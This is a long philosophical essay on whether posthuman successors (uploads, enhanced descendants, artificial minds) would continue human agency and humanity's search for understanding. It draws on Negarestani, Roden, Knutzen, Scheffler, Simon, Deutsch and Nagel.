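In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), the philosopher Reza Negarestani applies Brandom's ideas to what it means to be human, which he treats as a commitment rather than a biological fact. He distinguishes sentience, which includes reliable responses to the environment, from sapience, the ability to acknowledge rules and to give and ask for reasons. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it does not know that a red thing cannot be green all over.

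Anyone who makes a commitment has to work out what else it involves and revise it when problems appear. Negarestani concludes that people who commit themselves to humanity also commit themselves to revising what humanity is. New information can overturn earlier conclusions in this process, as it can't in a deduction, so nobody can say at the start where the revisions will end. He calls this position inhumanism, though he regards it as an elaboration of Enlightenment humanism rather than a rejection of it.

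Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, says that the rational agency that carries out these revisions is "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". He expects that people will be able to break reasoning down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, and so automate it. The resulting picture of humanity may keep so few familiar features that one should ask whether it is still useful to call it human. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, summarizes the thesis and says that he now has critical objections to it, but leaves them for another occasion.

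Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, tries to explain how reason could have arisen in an animal and could later do without the animal. He starts with simple systems such as plant roots, which grow towards water through hormonal signals, without representing the soil. Animals with central nervous systems can combine information from several sources into a simulation of their surroundings, and some can include themselves in the simulation and choose between courses of action. But evolution shaped these simulations for particular problems, and ours are good at faces, tools and other people's moods.

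Wolfendale thinks language lets people escape these limits. We evolved to judge how heavy things are near the Earth's surface, but the concept of mass gets its meaning from exact rules that connect it to force and acceleration, so physicists can apply it on the Moon or to calculations that nobody could picture. Wolfendale calls this "un-framing" a problem, after the frame problem in early artificial intelligence. A program that reasoned about how to cook an omelette had to be told explicitly what was irrelevant, such as that a change in the weather does not affect how egg proteins set. Animals avoid this difficulty because their habits already limit what they take into account. People have such habits too, but can put them into words and change them.

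According to Wolfendale, language and tools also changed the species that used them, by favouring bodies and brains that could learn from a culture. He doesn't think reason has to remain tied to those bodies. He compares it to an information-processing protocol that could run on a different platform, and writes that it could "ensoul" entirely alien bodies, making them responsible for their thoughts and actions as it has made us responsible for ours.

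Artificial minds formed from human culture could do very well by this standard, since they would learn our arguments along with our language. But they would have to hold themselves to the rules of reasoning, not just predict what people who follow those rules would say. Uploads and enhanced descendants would have to meet the same condition, though we would be less likely to doubt that they did.

The rationalist view allows a successor to discard nearly everything that people now love about being human, as long as it has good reasons at each step. Negarestani accepts this consequence. The view will not satisfy those who, like Agar, mainly want future people to enjoy the things we enjoy.

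### Roden on descent and disconnection

Roden's central claim, which he calls speculative posthumanism, is that a series of technical changes could turn our descendants into beings who are no longer human. This claim is only about what is possible, and does not require the runaway growth of intelligence that Vinge predicted or imply that posthumans would be better than us. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) stresses that this neutrality separates it from transhumanism.

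Roden distinguishes the narrow human from the wide human to say what posthumans would descend from. The narrow human is the species *Homo sapiens*. The wide human is the whole network of people, tools, languages and institutions. Something belongs to this network if it depends on the network to keep working and contributes to it. Pet pigs and toothbrushes are therefore wide humans, while people are both narrow and wide humans.

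Roden has good reasons for taking the network seriously. We can multiply large numbers because we learn written numerals and methods for calculating with them. Human inventions have also altered our bodies. Roden cites evidence that dairy farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, favoured genes that let adults digest milk. If our ancestors became human partly through technology, it would be odd to count only biological offspring as our descendants.

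Roden (2013) defines an entity as a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process caused by either (a) a part of the wide human, whether biological, technological or both, or (b) a wide human descendant. If engineers and their computers build a machine, it is a wide descendant under (a). If that machine then builds another without any help, the second is a wide descendant under (b), and so is anything the second one builds. Like Parfit's psychological continuity, this relation can run along a chain of any length. But Roden requires only that each thing produce the next, not the strong mental connections that Parfit required at every step.

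According to Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the wide human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of a being that did. He calls such beings "feral" because they can function and reproduce outside the human network. An upload that depends on people to maintain its computer is not posthuman in this sense, however strange its thoughts are, and neither is Bostrom's 500-year-old woman if she still relies on shops. Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every abandoned ship and discarded phone would be posthuman.

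Roden requires an agent to have only some degree of functional autonomy, which is a capacity to maintain itself by making use of the world. It does not have to be a person who can justify its actions. A severe loss of functional autonomy can be painful for us, as arthritis is, while learning a new skill increases it. A review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that posthumans could therefore be agents without being moral agents.

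### Why the definition leaves out improvement and essence

Words such as "enhancement" imply that we can measure humans and posthumans on the same scale, which Roden does not want to assume. He mentions the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective whose great powers come from a network of drones that cannot reflect or act as individuals. Such a collective would surpass us in some ways and fall far short of us in others. If the definition of a posthuman required improvement, we would have to decide whether the Borg were better than us before we could decide whether they were posthuman.

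Roden also avoids defining humans by an essence, a set of properties that nothing could lack and still be human. An essence would be convenient for ethics. If humans were essentially moral agents, for instance, losing moral agency would be one way to become posthuman, and we could judge it accordingly. Roden compares this to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not.

Roden objects mainly that essences seem to explain nothing in science. New species arise because natural selection acts on differences between individuals, and nothing imposes a form on them. Roden follows philosophers who regard a species as one large, scattered individual rather than a type, and he regards the wide human the same way. Posthumans would then emerge when part of that individual broke away to become another. On Agar's related account, posthumans would be a population that no longer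 interbreeds with ours. Roden thinks this relies too heavily on the biology of the past, since laboratories can already move genes between species and some posthumans might not reproduce sexually.

This answers critics who say that the idea of a posthuman presupposes a human essence, and Roden is convincing on that point, according to the review of *Posthuman Life*. It is less effective against the rationalists, who can agree that *Homo sapiens* has no essence and still say that answering to reasons is what they want successors to continue. Negarestani rejects a fixed human nature as firmly as Roden does.

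### Descendants who do not share our agency

Since wide descent requires no mental resemblance, our descendants could stop being agents of our kind. In one of Roden's examples, their minds share "non-symbolic workspaces" that support very rich thinking without language. After a while they might no longer need to speak. Without the culture that language makes possible, they might also lose the capacity for propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru or the wish that it were Christmas.

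These thinkers could hardly take part in the practices Brandom describes. They would make no assertions, so they could not notice conflicts between their assertions or ask one another for reasons. They might respond to our history, but not by overruling our judgements and explaining why. Roden thinks they might split off from human society much as a new species does from an old one, perhaps gradually. Some might keep a vestigial ability to talk to us.

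The example may assume too much about what a format can do. Mathematicians sometimes reason with diagrams, and one diagram can show that another is wrong. If posthumans could detect and correct mistakes in a non-linguistic format, they might still be answering to reasons in a way rationalists would have to recognise.

Roden's other, more extreme example, from *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, is the hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. If the taste of milk brought back unpleasant memories, a human might need hours of therapy to break the association, while a hyperplastic agent would find the physical states responsible and disconnect them.

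Roden argues that such agents would have no use for the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, the theory that every mental event is also a physical event but no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones. We decide what someone believes by trying to make sense of the person as a whole, and later evidence can always lead us to revise our judgment. Physical theories work differently, so no one could deduce what a person believes from a complete physical description of their brain.

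A hyperplastic agent changes itself at the physical level and, if Davidson is right, cannot deduce from a physical change what it will then believe or want. We predict each other with rough generalisations, for example that people usually keep a belief until they meet evidence against it. These work because our brains stay much the same from one day to the next. A hyperplastic agent could not rely on them, since its next alteration might delete a belief regardless of the evidence. To plan, it would have to use terms other than belief and desire, and so would anyone trying to predict it.

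This would make hyperplastic agents a limiting case for Korsgaard. A person who cures her cowardice wants to become brave and knows roughly what bravery is. An agent that could not tell what it would want after an operation would not be the author of the result in the way she is, even though it might seem to be the most complete author of its own character because it alters itself without any surgeon's interference.

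A weak point in Roden's argument is that Davidson's denial of strict laws linking brains and minds does not rule out dependable rules of thumb. A hyperplastic agent that changed one small part of its structure at a time could still use its past experience as a fairly good guide. The milk example even seems to require such rules, because the agent has to know which physical change will remove which memory. The argument works best for an agent that constantly rebuilds its whole structure. Roden (2018) treats hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like ours, and uses it to suggest that our concept of agency may be too parochial to apply to every possible agent.

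### Whether thought has to be interpretable

Davidson would probably have denied that an agent we could never interpret was thinking. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out Davidson's argument from the essay "Thought and Talk". To believe something is to hold it true, which requires grasping that it might be false. A believer therefore needs the concept of a belief, which Davidson thought creatures could acquire only by interpreting one another's speech. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If its master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to answer this about a creature that does not talk.

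To match a speaker's words with meanings, interpreters have to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly reasonable. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He argued on related grounds against the idea of a conceptual scheme that nobody could translate into ours. If he was right, either we can interpret posthumans, in which case they share a great many of our beliefs and standards, or they are not thinkers, and their activity is closer to a natural process than to human action.

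In response, Roden concedes in a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, that alien posthumans would have to be interpretable in principle, but not necessarily by us. In a 2013 paper, he denies that posthumans would be uninterpretable in principle, because saying that no human could ever understand them would imply that human minds have an essential limit, and he has rejected human essences. We might still fail to understand them in practice. But the technology that produced them might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman formats, and "Posthuman Studies" could then become a real field of research.

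Roden nevertheless concludes in his paper on hyperplastic agents that they would be "radically uninterpretable". His wording suggests a way to resolve the apparent contradiction. He writes that we could not understand these agents without abandoning the framework we use to understand ourselves. By "radically uninterpretable" he may mean that we could not interpret them by applying the principle of charity and attributing beliefs to them, which leaves open whether we could understand them by some other method. To acquire that method, a person might have to become rather like them.

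Roden also questions whether rationalists are entitled to set conditions on all agents in advance. He calls their position bounded posthumanism. One defender, Daryl Wennemann, holds that any posthuman agent would be a person who can reflect and answer to reasons as a member of a community. In Brandom's version, animals became rational when they began to treat one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect, at first by little more than rewarding and punishing it. Roden objects that rewards and punishments never settle which rule is in force. If every ticket-holder so far was born within five miles, a doorkeeper who lets them all in may be following the rule "admit anyone with a ticket" or the rule "admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles".

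Brandom could reply that the right rule is the one a competent interpreter would see in the behaviour. But then we would have to explain who counts as a competent interpreter without appealing to the same rules. Roden makes a similar complaint about Davidson, that the meaning of "interpretable in principle" is unclear until we say who the interpreter is.

This is a serious gap in the rationalists' account of how reasoning began, but it does not show that there could be agents who don't reason. Roden (2018) admits that his own position is uncomfortable too. If hyperplastic agents are possible, the concept of agency applies to things we could never recognise as agents, and it is hard to see how a concept could do that. If we insist instead that agents are whatever we would call agents, we are using present human habits to decide what the future can contain.

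Whether beings we could never interpret would continue our agency may not depend on whether Davidson or Roden is right. Davidson would say that such beings do not think, and Roden would say that they act without beliefs and desires. On either view, they would not take up and correct our commitments, so the rationalists would not count them as continuing our agency, even though they descended from us. The go-betweens would differ because they could at least try to express our commitments in the new format.

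### The posthuman impasse

Roden's theory creates a problem for anyone making decisions about technology now. He says we could account for posthumans by assessing the ethical consequences of helping to create them, or discount them and consider only how our technology affects humans and modestly enhanced humans. Accounting for posthumans seems obligatory, since they would result from our actions and a great deal might be at stake. But it may be impossible if their lives are too different for us to judge. Discounting them is possible but seems irresponsible. Roden calls this dilemma the posthuman impasse.

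Roden's example is Economics 2.0, from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which automated agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to keep up. They also pulverise inhabited planets for more "productive" purposes. Stross can make this seem dreadful because he is writing the story. But Roden thinks that if we met real posthumans who differed from us as much as we differ from other primates, we might be unable to evaluate their way of life fairly.

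Roden responds that we could in principle evaluate posthumans, but can't judge them now because we have never seen any. He expects a disconnection to be diachronically emergent, meaning that nobody could work out its important features from the initial conditions without letting the process run. Once it had happened, people could study the results and predict similar cases. He concludes that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we also have an interest in making them or becoming posthuman so that we can evaluate them. In the 2011 abstract, he prefers becoming posthuman to watching others do so, because participants might be able to shape the result.

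Becoming posthuman would teach us things that no theory could, but an interest in knowing something is not always a good reason to find out. A chemist may have an interest in knowing whether a new compound is poisonous, but she should not drink it. People who became posthuman might also judge the result by standards they had acquired on the way, as new parents do in L. A. Paul's example.

Roden considers the objection that we should take precautions instead. Every version of the precautionary principle places a heavier burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause widespread harm than on those who oppose it. Since nobody can show beforehand that a disconnection will go well, the principle seems to forbid seeking one. Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision about technology,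 including a decision to give one up, since abandoning the systems we depend on could also be disastrous.

A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of possible harm before we act. Roden argues that this evidence will not exist until the technology is nearly able to produce a disconnection. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal languages that later contributed to computer programming, and no forecaster of the time could have predicted the effects. So he thinks even cautious people have to put themselves in a position to recognise the dangerous technologies. He concludes that trying to create or become posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

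That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If the evidence appears only when a technology is about to produce posthumans, cautious people have a reason to go that far and look, but they could still stop there. To stop, they would have to notice that they had reached that point. The review of *Posthuman Life* takes up Roden's worry that we might not realise we were crossing a bridge until we looked back from the other side. This seems especially likely if disconnection happens slowly, as Roden thinks it might with thinkers who gradually give up language.

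In his 2018 paper, Roden is less confident that the impasse has a solution. He writes that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the deliberation, because we could get the knowledge we need only by changing, and the change might also alter the norms we would use to judge it. Go-betweens who could talk to both humans and posthumans would make the problem easier, since they could report on posthuman life before everyone else had to choose. But the first go-betweens would have to take on that role without such reports.

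## The search for understanding as a project passed between generations

People who cannot judge posthuman life as a whole may still hope that posthumans will succeed at something in particular. A physicist who has spent forty years on a problem might want somebody to solve it eventually and not mind if the solver were very strange. Posthumans could continue us by taking up work we leave unfinished, above all the attempt to understand nature.

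The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, denied that the happiness people would have is a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to survive. In a passage quoted in Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023), he wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because the story had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. He regarded this as a personal preference and did not claim that everyone ought to share it.

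Parfit described a similar view near the end of *Reasons and Persons*. A classical utilitarian would say that the worst thing about deliberately destroying humanity would be the lost happiness. Others would point instead to the loss of what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a just world community. They would consider extinction extremely bad because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future generations.

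### Projects that people can finish

Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into an explanation of why extinction would be bad. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one type of stone tool to the next, but people have gone from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries. Since this development seems to have only just begun, Knutzen thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would cut that development short. The more usual explanation is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of happy lives, but philosophers who, like Bennett, see no reason to add happy people to the world do not find this persuasive. Knutzen suspects there is such a reason, perhaps a weak one, and offers unfinished work as a further reason why extinction would be bad, which holds even if there is no reason to add happy people.

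A project is telic if it has a goal that people can reach or approach. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal he describes as the systematic comprehension of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said, after visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It makes little sense to ask whether it would be good for humanity to finish painting. In Knutzen's terms, art has perpetuation-value, which means that continuing it is good. Science also has progress-value, because completing it or getting closer to completing it is good. The goal has to be worth reaching for some independent reason, since having started a climb is not in itself a reason to reach the summit.

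Knutzen gives justice a smaller role than Parfit's list might suggest. Feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe, but the duty to prevent hunger is not a reason for there to be people in a thousand years, because nobody would go hungry if there were no people. Knutzen thinks finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

Scientists seldom live to see where their work leads, and Knutzen compares them to runners in a relay race lasting several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, including members who died long before. Knutzen also says that it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own tiny contribution, and that people who contribute nothing can still want the team to succeed. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, similarly bases our concern for humanity's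 future on our attachment to it rather than our contribution to it.

Knutzen calls a future with this kind of progress meaningful, and he distinguishes its meaning from the welfare of the people in it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two futures have the same average welfare and ten billion people in each generation. One lasts a hundred generations, but science soon stalls. The other lasts fifty and ends with a complete account of nature. The first contains twice as much welfare, and the people in it may lead meaningful lives, with friends and worthwhile work. If it can be reasonable to choose the second, as Knutzen thinks, progress must matter for some reason besides making people better off.

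Knutzen considers the objection that scientific progress might seem pointless if it benefits no one. The objection compares it to people all over the Earth holding up lights to form a pattern that would be beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it from there and the participants get nothing out of it. Knutzen has some sympathy with this but replies that scientists, unlike the people with the lights, are pursuing something of genuine value. His reply is convincing as long as somebody understands the finished theory, but a proof that a machine printed and nobody read would be rather like the unseen pattern.

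### Scheffler on preserving what we value

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He expects that many of our activities would come to seem less worthwhile. Cancer research would be especially vulnerable, because a cure may be far off and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long period. Researchers already carry on knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, but they would be discouraged to know that nobody else would be alive afterwards. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after our own deaths "the afterlife", and concludes that in some respects it matters more to us than our own survival.

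Scheffler's explanation is that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last. Because we die, we rely on traditions to preserve what we value, and we think of ourselves as its custodians until our successors take over. We also want to feel at home in the future. If our friends or our nation will outlive us, Scheffler writes, the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. In his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that our existing attachments give us powerful reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue indefinitely.

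The difference between Scheffler and Knutzen is clearer if we imagine two posthuman societies. One keeps our concert halls, languages and laboratories exactly as they are but never discovers anything. The other has let the concert halls fall down but has explained how life began. Scheffler's conservatism seems to favour the first society, while progress-value favours the second. Knutzen even says that, from the perspective of each generation in Scheffler's account, culture might as well stand still for ever. This is slightly unfair to Scheffler, who uses cancer research as a leading example, and Knutzen does grant that people with progressive values will want to see progress. But Scheffler thinks progress matters because people are attached to it, whereas Knutzen thinks completing a worthwhile project is good whether or not anyone in particular is attached to it.

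Knutzen's view also has an advantage if humanity will not last for ever. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, an essay on Scheffler's lectures, considers the claim that our lives can have value only if people with valuable lives come after us. The last generation could not meet this condition, so their lives would lack value, and so would the lives of every generation before them. The essay compares this to a Ponzi scheme. It leaves open whether Scheffler would accept the claim, but finds it hard to see how he could stop short of it. A relay avoids the problem because the last runner does not need a successor, and even a team that never finishes can get closer to the line. The essay also lists goods that need no future, such as music, friendship and the enjoyment of using one's intellect, so a student who comes to understand why the sky is blue has gained something even if humanity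 is about to end.

### Whether the reasons end when science does

Knutzen accepts that progress-value is limited. If humanity had never begun any telic projects, or had completed all the valuable ones, unfinished business would give us no reason to regret extinction. Masny, in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that this does not follow if the meaning of humanity's history resembles the meaning of a single life. Masny relies on Susan Wolf's view that people's lives have meaning when they actively engage in worthwhile projects they care about. Many of these projects never end. The wider project of making art continues after builders finish a cathedral, and laws against slavery need constant effort to uphold. A population that had completed science would therefore still have meaningful things to do.

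A person can have a reason to pursue a project they haven't started. Even the Blob, a character Wolf describes as spending life in "hazy passivity", has a reason to take up a worthwhile project. Masny argues that a humanity without science, art or moral reform would likewise have a reason to begin them, and so a reason to survive long enough to do so.

Masny also disputes Knutzen's claim that meaning depends on history in a way that welfare does not. Knutzen had objected that people who care only about total welfare should prefer one huge happy generation to a trillion smaller ones if its total welfare were higher. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in five decades with one in which the same number, equally engaged, complete it over five thousand years. These futures seem equally meaningful. We expect science to need many generations only because it happens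 to be difficult.

All this depends on the analogy with individual lives. Masny acknowledges that Knutzen could reject it, though Knutzen would then need a separate account of what makes a collective history meaningful. The example of the five decades also assumes that billions of people take part either way, so it leaves open whether something would be lost if a single very fast mind finished physics in an afternoon without anyone else taking part.

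Masny's argument seems right about extinction, but it makes less difference to continuation. If the reasons do not depend on having begun, successors who ignored our science and started their own could have as meaningful a history as if they had carried on from us. But that history would continue ours only if something connected their work with what we did.

### What puts a posthuman on the same team

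Knutzen does not discuss nonhuman successors. Towards the end of his paper, he describes scientific progress as future human beings carrying the baton forward, and adds that it does not matter which human beings they are. His argument hardly seems to require them to be human, since the goal is to understand nature. He even allows that there may be limits to what finite minds like ours can grasp. The ethicist Jonathan Glover, in *Genetic Ethics and Neuroethics*, asks whether such limits exist and whether we should try to overcome them. If they exist, humans might be unable to complete the project, and people who want it completed would have a reason to hope for posthumans. A further question is whether humans could share in results they could not follow.

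Unlike a relay race, science has no list of team members drawn up before the start. We therefore need some other way to decide whether a posthuman is continuing our search for understanding or pursuing a separate one alongside us.

One possible condition for continuing the project is that successors use our results. Enhanced descendants would do this by going to school, and uploads would begin with whatever their originals knew. Artificial minds formed from human culture might do it more thoroughly than any human scholar, since they could draw on the literature of every field. The strangers from the distant planet would not meet the condition, because they would bring their own science. People can also take up earlier work after a long gap. European mathematicians in the sixteenth century studied and extended the work of Archimedes, who had been dead for more than 1,700 years, and most of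 us would say they carried it on.

But someone can use scientific results without doing science. A weapons manufacturer may rely on physics every day without trying to learn anything about nature. The descendants who care only about arranging pebbles might use our geometry to improve their spirals, but that would not mean they had taken over our search for understanding.

Perhaps successors also have to share our goal. The strangers do, since they want to know how the world works, but two groups can pursue the same goal without being part of the same project. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and neither was continuing the other's work. Our goal is also hard to define exactly. Newton hoped to learn about God by studying nature, and many physicists today don't, yet we regard them all as contributors to the same science. A definition loose enough to include everyone from Babylonian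 astronomers to particle physicists would include almost any posthumans who investigate nature, while a more precise one may exclude some of our own predecessors. Uploads and enhanced descendants would probably begin with our goal, and could revise it for good reasons while still continuing the project. An artificial mind might have learned all our science but have a different goal, such as making its owner rich.

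Since Knutzen values science as the pursuit of something good in itself, he might prefer successors who want understanding for its own sake. A strict version of this condition would disqualify much of human science. Scheffler's cancer researchers want to save lives, many scientists also want a salary or a reputation, and the farmers who feed them may have no interest in science. Knutzen suggests in a note that a collective process might be meaningful if enough participants find it meaningful. Similarly, we could require only that enough successors are curious for curiosity to guide much of their research.

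The strangers would pass this test, and so would uploads of curious people, but enhanced descendants might not. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, worries that parents who could choose their children's genes might concentrate on physical or intellectual abilities and forget about a sense of humour, or fail to notice how much they valued emotional warmth. They could overlook curiosity in the same way. Their children might solve every problem anyone gave them but never wonder about anything themselves. Artificial minds would be the hardest to judge, because excellent research does not reveal why the researcher did it. Better evidence would be whether such a mind spent its free time on questions with no practical use.

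Successors would not have to acknowledge earlier inquirers to continue their search for understanding. Nobody knows who first counted or who first noticed that some of the lights in the sky move against the others, but astronomers build on what those people did without thinking about them. Glover observes that we would like our remote descendants to resemble us a little, and to look back on us kindly if they remember us at all. This hope is understandable, and some successors might fulfil it. Uploads would remember us, and artificial minds could trace their ideas to human sources more accurately than we usually do. Enhanced descendants might honour us or find us embarrassing. Acknowledgement would not be enough to make successors part of the same project, since the strangers could build a monument to the extinct humans and then go back to their own physics without continuing anything of ours.

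It seems most plausible that successors are on our team if they build on our results and enough of them want to understand nature for its own sake. Acknowledgement would make the relationship warmer but is not essential. Uploads and enhanced descendants would qualify as long as they stayed curious, and artificial minds would qualify if they were curious to begin with. The strangers would not qualify when they landed. But if they found our libraries, learned something their own scientists had missed, and went on from there, they would have joined us to some extent, even though they had no human ancestors.

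Membership in the project probably comes in degrees, depending on how much of the successors' work rests on ours, which answers the objection that this makes it too easy to join. An alien who read a single human paper would hardly be continuing human science. But it would be odd to exclude successors because of their ancestry, since scientists publish for anyone who can use their work. In a blog post about Scheffler, Lawrence Crocker (2021) says he would be almost as interested in the flourishing of a distant humankind that included none of his own descendants as in one made up entirely of them. Crocker thinks Scheffler should go further in separating the successors who matter from the chain of procreation.

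### Simon on the end of the human story

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018) argues in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity* that humans and posthumans cannot belong to the same history. If he is right, the idea of a single team is less convincing. Historical narratives typically have a central subject, such as a nation, that keeps its identity as it changes. Between about 1750 and 1850, European philosophers came to see all of history as one story with humanity as its central subject. Condorcet thought that human faculties could improve without limit. Kant thought that our capacity for reason could develop fully only in the species, over many generations, and not in an individual. Knutzen quotes the essay in which Kant makes this claim to support the idea that each generation builds on the work of earlier ones.

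Transhumanists often present themselves as heirs to this tradition, which Simon thinks they have misunderstood. Enlightenment philosophers expected humans to fulfil a potential they already had, whereas transhumanists want to create beings who exceed anything humanly possible. Posthumans would therefore be a new central subject rather than a later stage of the old one. Between the two, Simon writes, there is "only change without continuity". He accepts that people can still tell the old story with posthumans as its goal, but he thinks this makes an unprecedented change look too familiar.

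Simon argues persuasively that if history is about humans developing human capacities, as in the philosophers' story, beings with quite different capacities cannot be its next chapter. But historians can choose other subjects. A history of astronomy may go from Babylonian observers to Greek, Arabic-speaking and European ones, who had different languages, religions and political institutions. Their work forms one story because they studied the same sky and used one another's records. Simon allows that scholars disagree about whether a narrative needs a central subject. A historian could take the attempt to understand nature as the subject, with humans as the people who carried it on for the first few thousand years. Simon could object that every astronomer so far has been human, and that this holds the story together. But the astronomers' use of one another's records explains why they belong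 in the story and their neighbours, who were also human, do not.

His argument also applies better to successors that arrive suddenly and are unlike anything before them, which is the case he has in mind. If enhanced descendants changed a little in each generation, historians would have no obvious place to end the human story. Glover points out that mutation and natural selection will probably make our descendants very different from us within a few million years anyway. So if a new kind of central subject must end the story, evolution would eventually end it even without technology.

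A history of science would be much narrower than the story Kant wanted to tell. Posthuman astronomers might belong in a history of science alongside Galileo, because they would have started from his observations and wanted to know more, but they might have no place in a history of marriage, cookery or football.

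## Whether humans share in understanding they cannot follow

Posthuman astronomers who started from Galileo's observations might eventually reach results that no human could follow. A human astronomer could be proud of those results and still wonder what part she had in the posthumans' understanding. People who hope that our successors will enlarge human understanding may mean that human beings will understand more, or only that an inquiry humans began will lead somebody to understand more. Suppose that in the year 3000 posthumans know why there is a universe at all, and a few unenhanced people still live among them. These people could ask for the answer, but it is not obvious what they would gain from hearing it.

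### Why being told is not enough

Understanding something means grasping how and why it is so, but a person can know that it is so with very little grasp of the reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks this person would keep asking questions until she saw how the cause produces the effect. Until then, she might be unable to say why most coasts have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once.

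Many philosophers think understanding involves abilities that belief alone does not. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what will happen if she changes a part. Alison Hills calls this sort of ability cognitive control. Someone who has it can repeat an explanation and also draw new conclusions from it.

Knowledge passes more easily than understanding by testimony, that is, by one person telling another. I can give you my knowledge that the next train arrives at 4:15 just by saying so, but a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure that her students will understand it. Linda Zagzebski attributes this difference to the need for each person to grasp things first-hand. Hills attributes it to understanding being an ability, and abilities in general are hard to pass on, as with juggling, which nobody learns from a description.

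Other philosophers think this exaggerates the difficulty. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", I seem to understand at once. On their view, a speaker can pass on understanding as long as the hearer already has the right conceptual background, which in this case is some experience of roads. This seems correct, but humans would lack the background they need to understand posthumans' explanations. They might still gain a little understanding. Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows the cause of something understands it to a low degree.

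In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Stephen Grimm (2006) argues, against most epistemologists, that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Even if he is right, a speaker cannot always pass understanding on by speaking. People are also poor judges of whether they understand something. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Readers of a popular book on posthuman physics could easily make the same mistake.

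### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that posthumans could understand anything that people cannot. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the part about hardware, Deutsch holds that human brains are universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Better hardware could therefore surpass our brains only in speed and memory, and we could make up the difference with the same technology, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper.

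Deutsch rejects the idea that there are things we could never understand, however much speed and memory we added. He argues that this is just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable, and that it amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. If we believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, he thinks, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to explain winter.

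In *David Deutsch*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether every human could explain what the cleverest humans can. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on an adult literacy survey, where people cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is "software", meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. He also guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons, though he thought the project would be highly immoral.

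The ape example shows how broadly Deutsch uses "can understand". If apes can understand quantum mechanics because someone could rebuild an ape's mind to do so, then humans can probably understand posthuman science in the same sense. But a human whose mind had been changed that drastically might well be posthuman. If Deutsch's argument works, it leaves open a path from our minds to our successors' minds, which supports continuity, but it does not show that people who stay as they are will be able to understand posthuman science.

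### Nagel, McGinn and Rees on the limits of human minds

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be truths humans can never understand. He imagined people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They could talk and solve problems, but they would never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If they were the only thinkers in the world, those truths would still hold, and a philosopher among them who claimed that their concepts could describe everything would be wrong. Nagel thought there might be beings who understand things we can't, just as we understand things these people can't. The example was partly a reply to Davidson, who denied that there could be thought we were unable to interpret.

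In a 1989 article, Colin McGinn applied a similar idea to the mind-body problem. He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He believed that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We can observe our experiences only through introspection and our brains only through the senses, as tissue in space, and he thought no concept we could form from either source would connect the two. Yet he insisted that the connection was natural and that a differently built mind might find it unremarkable.

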